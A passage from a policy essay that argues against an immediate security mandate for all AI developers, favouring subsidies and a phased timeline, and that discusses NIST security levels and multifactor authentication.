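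Some people would prefer to skip the subsidies and impose a mandate on everyone immediately. They can point out that models are already worth stealing, that the basic security measures are well known, and that designing a grant program delays protection. This argument is mostly right for the largest developers, and the revised plan gives them only a year.

For other organizations, an immediate mandate would have the same problem as a penalty without a subsidy. A university group or small chip-design firm that wanted to comply might be unable to afford it, and would then have to close its project, ask for a waiver or falsely claim to comply. Waivers would be common at first, and once the government had granted many, larger companies would ask for them too.

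A hurried mandate could also require the wrong things. *AI Integrity* (2026) favors having NIST set progressive security levels without rigid mandates, which would leave companies free to adopt better methods as they appear. That flexibility is valuable for measures experts still debate, such as limits on how fast data can leave a building, but much less so for multifactor authentication. UnitedHealth's policy already required multifactor authentication at Change, and guidance alone would have added nothing to that policy.
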